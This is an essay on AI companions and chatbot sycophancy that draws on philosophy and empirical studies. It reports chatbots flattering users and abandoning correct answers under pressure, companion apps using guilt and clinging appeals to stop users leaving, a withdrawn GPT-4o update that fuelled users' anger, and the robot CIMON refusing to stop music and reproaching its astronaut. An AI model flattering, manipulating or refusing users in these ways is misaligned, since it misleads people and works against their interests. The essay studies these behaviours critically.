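The philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson have proposed building "friendly AI", which copies only some parts of friendship. One of their examples is CIMON, a robot companion for astronauts on the International Space Station. In a 2018 demonstration, the astronaut Alexander Gerst asked it for his favourite song. CIMON then refused to stop the music, accused him of being mean, and asked whether he didn't like being there with it.

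CIMON was an exception, and Fröding and Peterson are more worried about machines that are too submissive. They think people who get used to ordering about something humanlike may start to treat other people the same way. They don't think treating an AI as a slave wrongs the AI, because they don't think it has any moral standing. They would rather have AI that sets boundaries and behaves as if it were a friend, while its users understand that it isn't one.

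Fröding and Peterson distinguish being friendly from being a friend. The staff of your favourite coffee shop may be friendly without being your friends. If you drink too much, a true friend may have to confront you about it, but nobody expects that of someone who is merely friendly. They conclude that a friendly AI need not confront an addict either, although a future AI capable of real friendship would have to.

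A companion chatbot that followed this rule would give up the part of a friend's work that matters most here, in the cases where it is most needed. The coffee-shop comparison is also poor, because a barista doesn't know how much you drink, whereas someone who uses a companion app may tell it about his drinking every night. A doctor who heard the same story and said nothing would be failing at her job, even though she isn't a friend. Whether someone ought to speak up depends partly on what they know and how much the other person relies on them, not only on whether the two are friends.

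Fröding and Peterson's examples go further than their rule. They say that a friendly AI would stop a drunk user from driving, even if it had to hurt him slightly. They also imagine a "social AI" that notices when someone keeps lying on social media, explains why this is bad, and helps him practise doing better. They expect such a system to contradict, criticise and reprimand its user. It is hard to see why it should reprimand a liar but leave a drinker alone. Perhaps they mean only that it is allowed to stay silent about the drinking. Either way, the social AI is the better proposal, and it is much more like a coach than a barista.

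### Reflection, disclosure and trying out identities

In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, Muriel Leuenberger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, discusses how AI companions affect people's picture of themselves. We get much of that picture from others. We may think we are funny because people laugh at our jokes, or stubborn because they tell us we are. Leuenberger finds several ways a chatbot could help with this.

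The first is reflection. Conversation with a companion is all about the user, which can prompt introspection much as a diary does. People may also find it easier to tell a chatbot about something embarrassing, or something that human listeners find hard to hear because it is shocking or they have heard it many times. Leuenberger thinks that talking this way can sometimes reveal inconsistencies and self-deception.

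Companions also let people try out identities. A shy man can practise being assertive, and someone else can express a side of himself he has never shown anyone. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of 22,374 online discussions about Character.AI, found people using the app in this way and described it as a "socio-emotional sandbox". The study also found that users could end up attached or embarrassed. The app is a good place to practise, but the shy man can't learn there how his colleagues will react to his new manner.

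Leuenberger gives two reasons why companions are nevertheless bad at correcting self-deception. A companion knows only what its user chooses to share, because it can't watch him or ask anyone else about him. It also tends to agree with him. The two problems make each other worse. A man who believes his wife is unreasonable will describe their quarrels as he remembers them, which will probably make her sound unreasonable. Even an impartial listener might side with him on that evidence, and a companion that tends to agree with him almost certainly would.

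She also describes a kind of correction that needs no words. People who are cruel to a friend usually see the friend get hurt or angry, or leave. AI companions tend not to resist cruelty or get angry enough, so a user may not notice that his behavior is harmful, and may even feel encouraged. A developer could train a chatbot to object to abuse, which would give the user useful information about how people react, whether or not the abuse hurt the chatbot.

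One of her remedies is to let users adjust how agreeable the chatbot is. That would help users who already suspect that they hear too much praise. But a man who thinks that his wife is unreasonable and that he is a good judge of people has no obvious reason to change the setting.

### The chatbot as Socrates

Some philosophers want an AI that questions its users instead of advising them. Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, reject two other designs. In one, the machine works out what is right and people obey. Lara and Deckers object that this would replace moral judgement with blind faith, and that people who stopped making moral decisions would get worse at it. In the other, the user chooses or ranks some values and the machine recommends whatever best fits them. A user who wanted to be a good Catholic, for example, could pick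 an adviser designed by Catholic experts. Lara and Deckers think this still leaves the user too passive and gives him little reason to question the values he started with.

In their own design, the user always proposes a solution first and always makes the final decision. In between, the system tests his reasoning as Socrates tested people's definitions. Suppose a man has stopped visiting his mother in her care home and says that his visits upset her. The system could do the following:

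- ask what makes him think so, and whether the facts support it;
- ask what he means by "upset", since she may have cried because he was leaving;
- point out that he said last week that he hated the drive, which is a different reason;
- tell him that most people would expect him to visit, and ask why his case is different;
- warn him that he has slept badly and may not be thinking clearly;
- once he has decided, help him work out how to do it.

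Lara and Deckers wrote before chatbots like ChatGPT existed and imagined sensors that would monitor the user's body for tiredness and hunger. A current language model can ask most of the questions. The method also suits a system that has only the information its user provides, because contradictions can be found in the user's own statements. If the man has given two different reasons for staying away, the chatbot can detect that without any information from his mother.

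But a consistent story can still be false. If he had never mentioned the drive, the questions might have led him to a better-argued excuse. This is a danger with clever people, who are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) defends the same aim of strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves rather than steering their behaviour. In *AI moral enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels build on the idea but doubt that the assistant should speak with a single voice. They object that designers who picture AI as an oracle assume we already know many things about ethics that we are still working out, and they argue that some more modest designs also run into this problem. They propose several AI mentors, each with its own point of view. A user who heard a few of them argue about his mother would be less likely to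 mistake one opinion for the truth, but he could also keep consulting them until one gave him the advice he wanted, such as to stay at home.

Lara and Deckers expect people to choose software whose personality resembles their own, and they think an assistant that speaks in a way that fits a user's character and mood would win more trust. That is probably true, but it raises a further difficulty. Plutarch compared the flatterer to a chameleon, because flatterers take on the tastes and manners of whoever they are with, and he said he had no use for a friend who nodded whenever he nodded, since his shadow did that better. An assistant that sounded like its user could still ask hard questions, but the user would trust it partly for a reason unrelated to the quality of its questions.

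### A diary, a therapist and a strict teacher

Correcting someone as a friend does requires knowing them, judging well, being willing to displease them, wanting their good, and having enough standing to be heard. People already get some of this from sources other than friends, which show what a chatbot might manage.

A diary has no judgement or standing, but reading it can correct its owner. A woman who rereads three years of entries may find that she has complained about three different managers in the same words. She can see the pattern because the diary keeps what she wrote and adds nothing. A chatbot could point it out at the third complaint, before she rereads anything. But a chatbot also replies each time, and if every reply has blamed the manager, her record will contain three years of agreement alongside her complaints.

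The chatbot's replies may not have much lasting effect on loneliness either. Fisher's *The human advantage we're not leveraging* describes an experiment in which first-year college students spent two weeks exchanging daily texts with either a friendly chatbot or a randomly assigned fellow student, or writing short journal entries. Only texting with another student made them meaningfully less lonely. The result doesn't show which activity taught them most about themselves.

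A therapist also depends mostly on what the client tells her, but she can see him wince, and she may notice that he arrives late whenever they are due to discuss his father. A strict piano teacher depends even less on her pupil's account, because she hears the wrong notes herself. A chatbot is in the teacher's position when a user shows it the work he wants judged. It can read his whole novel, but it has to rely on his account of his marriage. We should therefore expect chatbots to be better critics of work than of conduct, if their makers train them to be honest. A general assistant with access to a user's email and calendar would know more about his conduct, and might see that he has cancelled on his brother four times, but many people would reasonably refuse to give it that access.

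Judgement includes knowing what is wrong and when to say so. Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing about how to live, and some of their advice is excellent, but timing is harder for them. A friend who knows you have just lost your job may save a criticism for next month. Most of the time a chatbot responds only when its user opens the app, so the user chooses when to talk and usually what about. A piano teacher, by contrast, decides when to stop a pupil and make him play the bar again.

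Willingness to displease doesn't require friendship. A strict teacher has it, and some pupils dislike her for years. It doesn't seem to require a mind either, since Plutarch's horse threw bad riders of every rank. Whether companies will build chatbots that displease their customers depends on training and money.

If Turkle and Helton are right, the thing a chatbot most clearly lacks is concern for the person's good. But a piano teacher who is bored by her pupils may still teach them well, because she has professional standards and follows a syllabus designed to make people better at the piano. Similarly, a chatbot could serve a user's good without caring about it, provided that its developers aimed at that good and knew roughly what it was. Concern gives a friend that aim, but it also makes her notice that you have gone quiet, ring to ask why, and keep trying after the first attempt goes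 badly. A developer could program a chatbot to check on its users and return to difficult subjects, but users would find it hard to tell this from engagement optimisation.

### Whose criticism counts

The most serious objection to the middle position concerns the remaining requirement, standing. An objector could grant that a chatbot might say everything a good friend would say, but deny that it would change anyone, on the grounds that criticism changes us only when it comes from someone whose regard we value and who risks something by giving it.

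Aristotle supports the point about regard in the *Rhetoric*, where he says that we feel shame before people whose opinion matters to us, and that nobody feels it before small children or animals. Kirkus Reviews' *Artificially Yours* reports Tiberius's view that chatbots can't genuinely admire us. If so, a chatbot can't think less of us either, even if it writes that it is disappointed.

This seems to be a problem for Leuenberger's list of benefits. She says people tell chatbots embarrassing things because they don't feel judged. If a man can tell a chatbot about his drinking without shame because it has no opinion of him, its disapproval is unlikely to shame him, and the easier he finds it to confess, the less its reply may matter to him.

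A friend who tells a man that he drinks too much risks losing him, so he has reason to believe that she means it and thinks it important. A chatbot risks nothing by telling him the same thing, and though its maker might lose a subscription, the maker isn't the one he is talking to. Lange (2026) argues in a preprint that this split between chatbot and maker also prevents reconciliation after a breach of trust, because the agent that acted and the entity the user deals with are different. If a friend's criticism turns out to be unfair, she can take it back and the two can make up. A chatbot can produce an apology, but on Lange's account it wouldn't come from the party responsible.

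Defenders of the middle position can reply that chatbots do influence people, whatever people think of a chatbot's regard for them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal topics with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and found that the longer they talked, the more closely their self-concepts came to match the chatbot's measured personality traits. In an experiment described by Stanford University (2026), people who discussed their conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right.

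These findings refute the claim that only people whose regard we value can change how we see ourselves. They are much weaker evidence that a chatbot's criticism would work. In the Stanford experiment, the chatbot told people something they were glad to hear. In Li and colleagues' study, people who enjoyed the conversation more also moved further towards the chatbot's traits. Flattery may work on us whoever it comes from, while we may be choosier about whose criticism we accept. Experiments with chatbots that disagree with their users are better evidence about the effects of criticism.

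Lara and Deckers go further and predict that an AI would persuade people more than human advisers do. They argue that we trust machines according to their record of success, and that we are wary of other people's faulty logic and weak wills. But nobody has a success rate for moral advice like the one for a navigation system, and a chatbot that learned to please people has weaknesses of its own. They argue more convincingly in the same paper that users will take a decision more seriously if they have reached it themselves. If the man works out for himself that he stays away from the care home because of the drive, he needs to trust only his own opinion, not the chatbot's.

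If users can check what a chatbot says, they can believe it even though it doesn't care about them and risks nothing by saying it, just as people believe a bathroom scale. If a chatbot points out that a woman interrupted someone in each of the four arguments she has described, she can reread her own messages to see whether that is true. Regard and risk matter more when we have to take a critic's word, because they are part of our evidence that the critic is sincere. Even then they aren't always necessary. People ask strangers on r/AmITheAsshole to judge them, although the strangers have no stake in them and risk nothing by judging.

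Socrates is a mixed example for those who want to build an artificial one. In Plato's *Symposium*, the politician Alcibiades says that only Socrates has ever made him feel ashamed. He can't answer Socrates's arguments, and while he listens he knows that he ought to change his life. Then he leaves, gives in to his love of popularity, and avoids Socrates to escape the shame. So the questions had some of their force because Socrates was the one asking them, as the objector would expect. But Alcibiades didn't reform even though he valued Socrates's regard very highly, so caring about the questioner's regard isn't enough to make someone change either.

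Lara and Deckers accept that their assistant can't directly supply motivation. They hope that good arguments will change what people feel, and that virtual reality might help by making our effects on others more vivid. These methods may work for some faults. The assistant's inability to motivate seems to matter least for faults that people haven't noticed, such as interrupting, where a reliable report may be all they need to start changing. It matters much more for faults that they know about and live with. A man who has drunk too much for ten years already knows it. He may need a reason to stop that matters more to him than the drink, and his daughter's distress could be that reason in a way that a chatbot's messages could not. The chatbot could still ask him what she has said about his drinking.

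## Whether a product rewarded for approval can be honest

### Whether a chatbot is a flatterer

Aristotle distinguishes the flatterer, who makes himself agreeable for money, from the obsequious man, who does so without wanting anything in return. A chatbot that praises a bad novel doesn't quite match either. Ryu, Kim and colleagues observe in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* that people flatter on purpose and for their own advantage, whereas sycophancy in a chatbot is a by-product of training it to suit users' preferences. The model earns nothing from its praise, but its owner does if users who enjoy the conversation keep paying for it.

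Suppose a waiter can't bear to displease anyone, and the restaurant owner keeps him on because customers order more wine from him. The waiter is only obsequious. The owner may never compliment anyone, but he knowingly profits from agreeableness, as Aristotle's flatterer does. If he had never noticed the effect on wine sales, it would be hard to accuse him of anything. A chatbot is roughly in the waiter's position, and the company that owns it is in the restaurant owner's position once it knows why customers stay. So whether anyone is flattering the user depends largely on what the company knows and what it does about it, which are both easier to find out than whether a model has motives.

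Ancient flatterers also picked people who were worth flattering, and Plutarch's examples are mostly kings and rich men. Chatbots flatter less selectively. *When the market asks no price* cites research in which models echoed users' opinions regardless of what expertise the users claimed.

### What flattery costs

The ethicists Nir Eisikovits and Cody Turner published an academic paper on AI sycophancy in February 2026. In their popular summary of it, *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, they use "sycophantic" to describe a chatbot's pattern of behaviour, not its character, because they think chatbots aren't aware of anything. They argue that sycophancy does harm whether it comes from a person or a machine. A general asking whether a division is ready for combat and a patient choosing an operation both need the facts, and an adviser that puts approval first may not supply them.

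Eisikovits and Turner also describe two psychological harms. Someone with a very obliging companion never quite knows whether his jokes are funny, and the doubt spoils his pleasure in hearing that they are. Constant praise also makes it harder for him to find his own weaknesses. These harms partly exclude each other, since praise he doubts is less likely to hide his weaknesses from him. Doubt may be rarer than they suppose, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a flattering AI more than a critical one.

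Drawing on Aristotle, they argue that true friendship requires trust and equality. A sycophant can't be trusted because he doesn't tell the truth, and he gives up his equal footing by saying only what the other person wants to hear. A developer could in principle answer the objection about trust by making a chatbot truthful, but the inequality of power would remain.

### How a slight preference for agreement becomes a habit

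Eisikovits and Turner name three causes of sycophancy. People often flatter each other online, so models learn from text that contains a lot of flattery. The people who rate answers during training like agreement. Agreeable chatbots also keep their customers and probably get more personal information out of them.

In work first released in 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that sycophancy was general among AI assistants and that human preference judgements were probably part of the reason (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), the assistants changed correct answers when users challenged them and gave kinder feedback on work that users claimed as their own. Human preference data also sometimes favoured answers that agreed with the user but were no more truthful.

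Suppose a man asks an AI companion whether he was right to miss his sister's wedding for a football match. One answer says he was entitled to his weekend, and the other says he should apologise to her. The rater comparing them has never met the sister and has no correct answer to check them against. Suppose also that when both answers are well written, such raters choose the agreeable one 60% of the time.

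The model that predicts raters' choices gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters prefer the agreeable answer by 60 to 40, its score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training for high scores normally includes a penalty for moving the chatbot far from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives the agreeable answer by *e* raised to the power 0.41/β. With β at 0.1, those odds rise about 58-fold, so a 60% preference among raters would turn a chatbot that took the man's side half the time into one that takes it 98% of the time.

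The numbers are invented, and real raters also reward accuracy at least when they can recognise it. But the direction of the effect is general. *When the market asks no price* describes a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues. They showed that sycophancy follows from the training objective when endorsing a user's beliefs tends to go with high reward.

Developers can counteract this by adding another score that penalizes unwarranted agreement. With a penalty of 0.6 in the example, the chatbot would side with the man about one time in eight. If a later change to the training halved the penalty to 0.3, it would side with him about three times in four. So a product rewarded partly for approval can be fairly honest, but a modest change in the balance of rewards can make it much less honest.

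Flattery may also come from rewarding qualities that everyone wants. *Helpful, harmless, honest* treats it as helpfulness taken too far, since assuming that the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. Warmth is a particular risk for companion apps, which sell it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) put the same questions to models before and after training for warmth, with and without a remark suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X". They compared the four sets of answers to separate errors caused by the remark from errors the models would have made anyway. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* insists that warmth isn't itself sycophancy, but a developer who trains a model to be warm may also make it more sycophantic.

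### When the user says goodbye

Engagement optimisation adds a reward for keeping people in the conversation, whether or not they are enjoying it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, including Replika, Character.AI, Chai and PolyBuzz. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

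In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion's reply used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted that he would miss something, such as a selfie the companion had just taken. A few described the companion physically holding him back. In one of the paper's examples, the companion says it exists only for the user and begs him not to leave. Aristotle's flatterer also seems to love more than he is loved, though few people can say so as shamelessly as this companion does.

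The audit used simulated users, so it doesn't show how often real people get such replies. De Freitas and colleagues separately examined real conversations on three platforms and found that between 11% and 23% included a goodbye. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so the tactics would mostly reach the keenest users. The audit also can't establish whether anyone designed these tactics. A character's clinginess might come from romantic fiction in the training data, but most of these companies earn more when people stay longer, so they have little reason to remove it.

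In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased people's use of the app after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The same tactics made them more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Time spent is therefore a poor measure even of pleasure, and a company that looked only at minutes of use could mistake an irritated customer for a contented one. The damage to the app's reputation gives companies some commercial reason to stop using these tactics.

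### Eleven models and a human baseline

Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their eleven-model study in *Science* in March 2026. In the 2,000 forum posts, the models cleared 51% of the writers whom the crowd had blamed. The study also used 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, and 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto university documents.

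For the advice and the harmful statements, the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. When the user asked for advice, human advisers approved in 39% of such replies, while the models approved in 77% to 94%, depending on the model. For the harmful statements, the models approved in 47% of such replies on average.

The paper's headline is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but the figures behind this are differences in percentage points, not relative increases. On the advice questions, the models averaged about 87%, 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results for the three sets of material. That average is rather artificial, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero only because the researchers had selected posts whose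 writers the crowd condemned, and they report no human rate for the harmful statements.

Leaving out replies that took no clear side also affects the result, because most replies took none. When all replies to the advice questions are included, the counts in Cheng and colleagues' preprint show explicit approval in about 12% of human replies and between 11% and 40% of the models' replies. Two of the eleven models were at about the human level, and the other nine were above it, most of them well above. The finding holds, but it is less uniform than the headline suggests.

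Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng doubted that popular online comments and expert replies represent ordinary human conversation, because humans are often sycophantic too (Simanaitis Says, 2026). Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgements from paid crowdworkers, but those were also strangers, and a friend would probably have been gentler than either group. The study therefore shows that chatbots were more indulgent than candid strangers, but not whether they were more indulgent than friends. Candid strangers seem the better comparison for judging honest correction.

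The models' approval rates on the harmful statements ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model. All of them were trained on human text and human preferences, so developers evidently have some control over how much their models flatter.

### What a newer model does

Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, and several generations have appeared since. In November 2026, Naveed and Fain reported tests of GPT-5.4-mini, a newer but small OpenAI model. They compared its ordinary behaviour with three versions that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, remain respectful, and change its mind only for a good reason. A "soft" sycophantic version was told to validate the user and criticise very gently,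 and a "hard" one was told to agree even if that meant sacrificing accuracy.

| Instructions | Correct on ordinary knowledge questions | Correct after a user argued for a wrong answer | Cleared both sides of the same dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| None | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Soft sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Hard sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The two columns of correct answers come from different sets of questions, so they can't be compared directly. But the four versions answered about equally well when nobody pressed them. They differed in whether they stuck to correct answers under pressure, which reflects willingness to displease rather than judgement.

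The last column comes from 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling one dispute from both parties' points of view. This test is useful because it relies less on a crowd's verdict. A model that tells a husband he did nothing wrong and then tells his wife the same is often siding with whoever is talking, though some quarrels are nobody's fault. Even the objective version cleared both parties in nearly a fifth of the pairs.

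Without special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on questions where a neutral model would average 50%. Its feedback on writing and mathematical work also changed with the user's opinion, even though the quality of the work stayed the same. Among comparisons in which the feedback differed, it became more positive in 95% when the user said he really liked the work and in 2% when he said he really disliked it.

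Models show some sign of improvement. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier study, models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in about 50%. But it offered emotional validation about as often as the older models (78% against 76%). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different mixtures of questions, and larger models of late 2026 may behave better or worse.

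### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that told users how smart and wonderful they were. The flattery was so heavy that the company began withdrawing the update within days. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing "It glazes too much", slang for praising excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is close to Plutarch's description of the flatterer who tells an angry man to punish.

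OpenAI explained that it trains models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the halved deduction in the wedding example.

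The checks before release failed to identify the model's sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong call. Users' approval was used both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had gone well, although people who are being flattered are poorly placed to judge that.

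OpenAI did not set out to flatter users. It withdrew a GPT-4o update that users had liked in testing, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. But withdrawing the update didn't make GPT-4o frank. Cheng and colleagues had tested a version from November 2024, before the update, and it approved of users' conduct in 91% of the advice replies that took a side.

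In the summer of 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o. Many subscribers had grown attached to the old model and complained. In response, Altman admitted that the company had botched the change, and OpenAI restored access. Eisikovits and Turner attribute the protest to the loss of a warm, enthusiastically agreeable tone. But on Cheng and colleagues' advice questions, GPT-5 approved of users as often as GPT-4o had, in 91% of the replies that took a side. The protesters may have missed the old model's manner more than its agreement. If so, a developer might be able to make the model more honest while keeping much of what people loved about it, although the research on warmth suggests that this takes some care.

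### What people choose

Complaints come from the most attached users, so they are weak evidence of what most people want. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran a fairer test in the last of their five studies. Each of 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o, without knowing how they differed. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. GPT-4o affirmed people so readily that the researchers had to add a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies.

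When asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective.

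After only three turns with each version, a majority preferred flattery, but 45% did not. Asking people which conversation they would continue also favours the more pleasant chatbot. The same people might have answered differently if asked which adviser they would want before a divorce. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues have good reason to doubt that letting users pick a chatbot's style would solve the problem, since many would pick a flattering one.

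In one of Naveed and Fain's user studies, people least liked the objective version, which resisted false claims best. This is the accuracy-approval gap in the paper's title. In the study, 200 people discussed public questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard sycophantic one. The objective version also scored lower than the version without instructions on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

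The gap may have more than one cause, because the objective version differed in manner as well as in how readily it agreed, and Naveed and Fain couldn't tell which difference people disliked. Plutarch complained that many people who try to be frank with their friends mistake abuse for honesty, and a chatbot may likewise state a fair objection coldly. A kinder tone would fix some of the problem if coldness is the cause, but it won't be enough if people simply dislike disagreement.

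The sycophantic versions received no detectably higher ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust than the model without special instructions. A company could therefore probably cut the worst flattery without lowering its ratings, which would start to fall only when the chatbot became franker than it ordinarily is.

In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails of complaint and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. Final quality didn't differ measurably between the more and less candid versions of the chatbot. But complaining about the wrong headphones is an easy task, so the result is weak evidence about whether candour helps someone about to send his brother a cruel letter.

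### Whether developers can train for honesty

The leading developers say they don't want their models to flatter users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the model ordinarily treats the user's instructions as the clearest sign of what the user values.

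That foundation suits most uses of an assistant, but it suits honest correction less well. A man who writes "just back me up on this" has given a clear instruction, but the friend he needs might ignore it. The document's other values, including care and human agency, leave room for the model to say it disagrees. How often it does so depends on training and can't be determined from the document.

Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, in which it asks them to avoid flattery and even white lies, and not to encourage reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we go back to because they do us good and not from compulsion. An Aristotelian would find little to object to in that, leaving aside whether a model can care.

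Eisikovits and Turner find Anthropic's approach promising because it teaches a model to follow principles instead of mirroring what users prefer. In the method the company calls Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings. In the wedding example, the choice between answers would no longer depend only on which one a stranger finds more pleasing. But the judging model has learned from human text and approval, so it may share the raters' weakness for pleasing answers.

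There is little evidence that published principles make models franker. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 approved of the user in 79% of the advice replies that took a side, below the average of 87% but still twice the human rate. Its approval rate for the harmful statements was 29%, against an average of 47%. But Google's Gemini scored almost the same (80% and 25%), and the small Qwen model approved of the harmful statements less often than either. Anthropic's constitution may have helped Claude, but these figures can't show that it did.

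There is better evidence that more honest behaviour is possible. Changing only its instructions raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82%, so the model OpenAI shipped could be considerably firmer than it was by default. A developer could go further and reward the model in training for giving the same verdict whichever party tells the story. This would partly make up for the lack of known correct answers in training on personal advice. It wouldn't be enough alone, because a model could earn the reward by always siding with husbands.

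A product rewarded for approval can be honest to the extent that its developer also rewards honesty and is willing to lose some approval for it. The developer must keep wanting to balance the two and must get that balance right in every update, whether or not the model values honesty for its own sake.

### A companion that answers to its owner

The sale of Character.AI in December 2026 shows how little a user can count on that. When the company announced the auction result, which still needed court approval, it said that the service would keep running and that users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats.

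A frank friend and a flatterer both need to know a person well, and users' chats with AI companions contain a great deal of such knowledge. Plutarch's flatterer studies his man in order to take on his tastes. When someone has confided in a character for two years, the chats already contain much of what such a flatterer would need to learn. A company that acquires the chats could use them to make its characters more perceptive about users' faults, or to learn which compliments make each user renew a subscription.

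The buyer could also change how the characters behave without changing their names or faces. In Naveed and Fain's tests, two versions of a model that differed only by a few paragraphs of instructions were right 82% and 9% of the time under pressure. A companion's honesty under the old owner would then be a poor guide to its behaviour under the new one.

Outside checks could make up for some of this. Eisikovits and Turner suggest requiring companies to run and publish sycophancy audits, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioural tests before a model is released. For a companion, such tests would have to cover long relationships, and the company would have to repeat them whenever the model, its instructions or its owner changed.

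## What agreement and disagreement do to people's judgement of themselves

A chatbot that tells a man he was right to miss his sister's wedding does little harm if he ignores it. Plutarch thought flatterers were dangerous because people believe them, and an honest critic helps only people who listen. Cheng and colleagues counted how often models take the user's side, and also ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants to test whether people believe them. Other researchers have studied political opinions and choices about money, and one large experiment seems at first to contradict the rest.

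### One conversation about a quarrel

In the first experiment (Study 2a), 804 people each imagined they had written one of four posts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. Forum users had blamed all four writers, while GPT-4o's responses had supported them. Participants did not know the forum's verdict. Each read an AI reply that either approved of the writer's actions or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to try to repair things, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

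Study 2b used the same posts with 801 people, some of whom were told that a human had written the reply. In Study 3, which came closest to ordinary use, each of 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed people's conduct about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of it.

In all three studies, people who met the flattering version were surer that they were in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% respectively. They were also less willing to attempt repair, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Percentages are an awkward way to report ratings on a scale that starts at 1, because the same one-point rise would be a larger percentage on a scale that started at 0. The published differences and percentages imply roughly these averages:

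| Study | Quarrel | In the right: after criticism | In the right: after flattery | Willing to repair: after criticism | Willing to repair: after flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a | Imagined | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 2b | Imagined | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | Their own | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The flattered groups all rated themselves a little above 5 for being in the right. The effect is smaller in Study 3 because people criticised over their own quarrel still rated themselves slightly above the midpoint of the scale, while people criticised over an imagined one rated themselves well below it. The quarrels were different, so the comparison is loose, but most of us find it easier to admit a fault in a role we are playing than in ourselves.

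This makes Study 3 the best evidence of the three about how people judge themselves. In the other two, a participant who read that she had done nothing wrong and then reported feeling in the right may only have been playing the role she was given. But the effect on willingness to make amends was also smallest in Study 3, at half a point on a seven-point scale. Even the flattered participants were, on average, more willing than unwilling to make amends.

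Participants' letters to the other person are slightly closer to actual behaviour than their ratings are. Flattery made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault in these letters, though 50% still did, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. This analysis was exploratory, and writing a letter for an experiment is much easier than writing one the other person will read.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission may be how flattery does harm in a quarrel. The reply tells the man who missed the wedding that he had earned his weekend, but doesn't mention his sister, who had kept a seat for him. Such a reply could be gentle, well written and free of compliments, and still leave out what he most needed to think about.

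### Tone, source and trust

Study 2a also varied the style of the reply. Some participants read a warm, informal version and others a neutral, machine-like one. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how right people thought they were or how willing they were to try to repair the relationship. Making a flattering chatbot sound more like a machine would therefore probably not make it safer.

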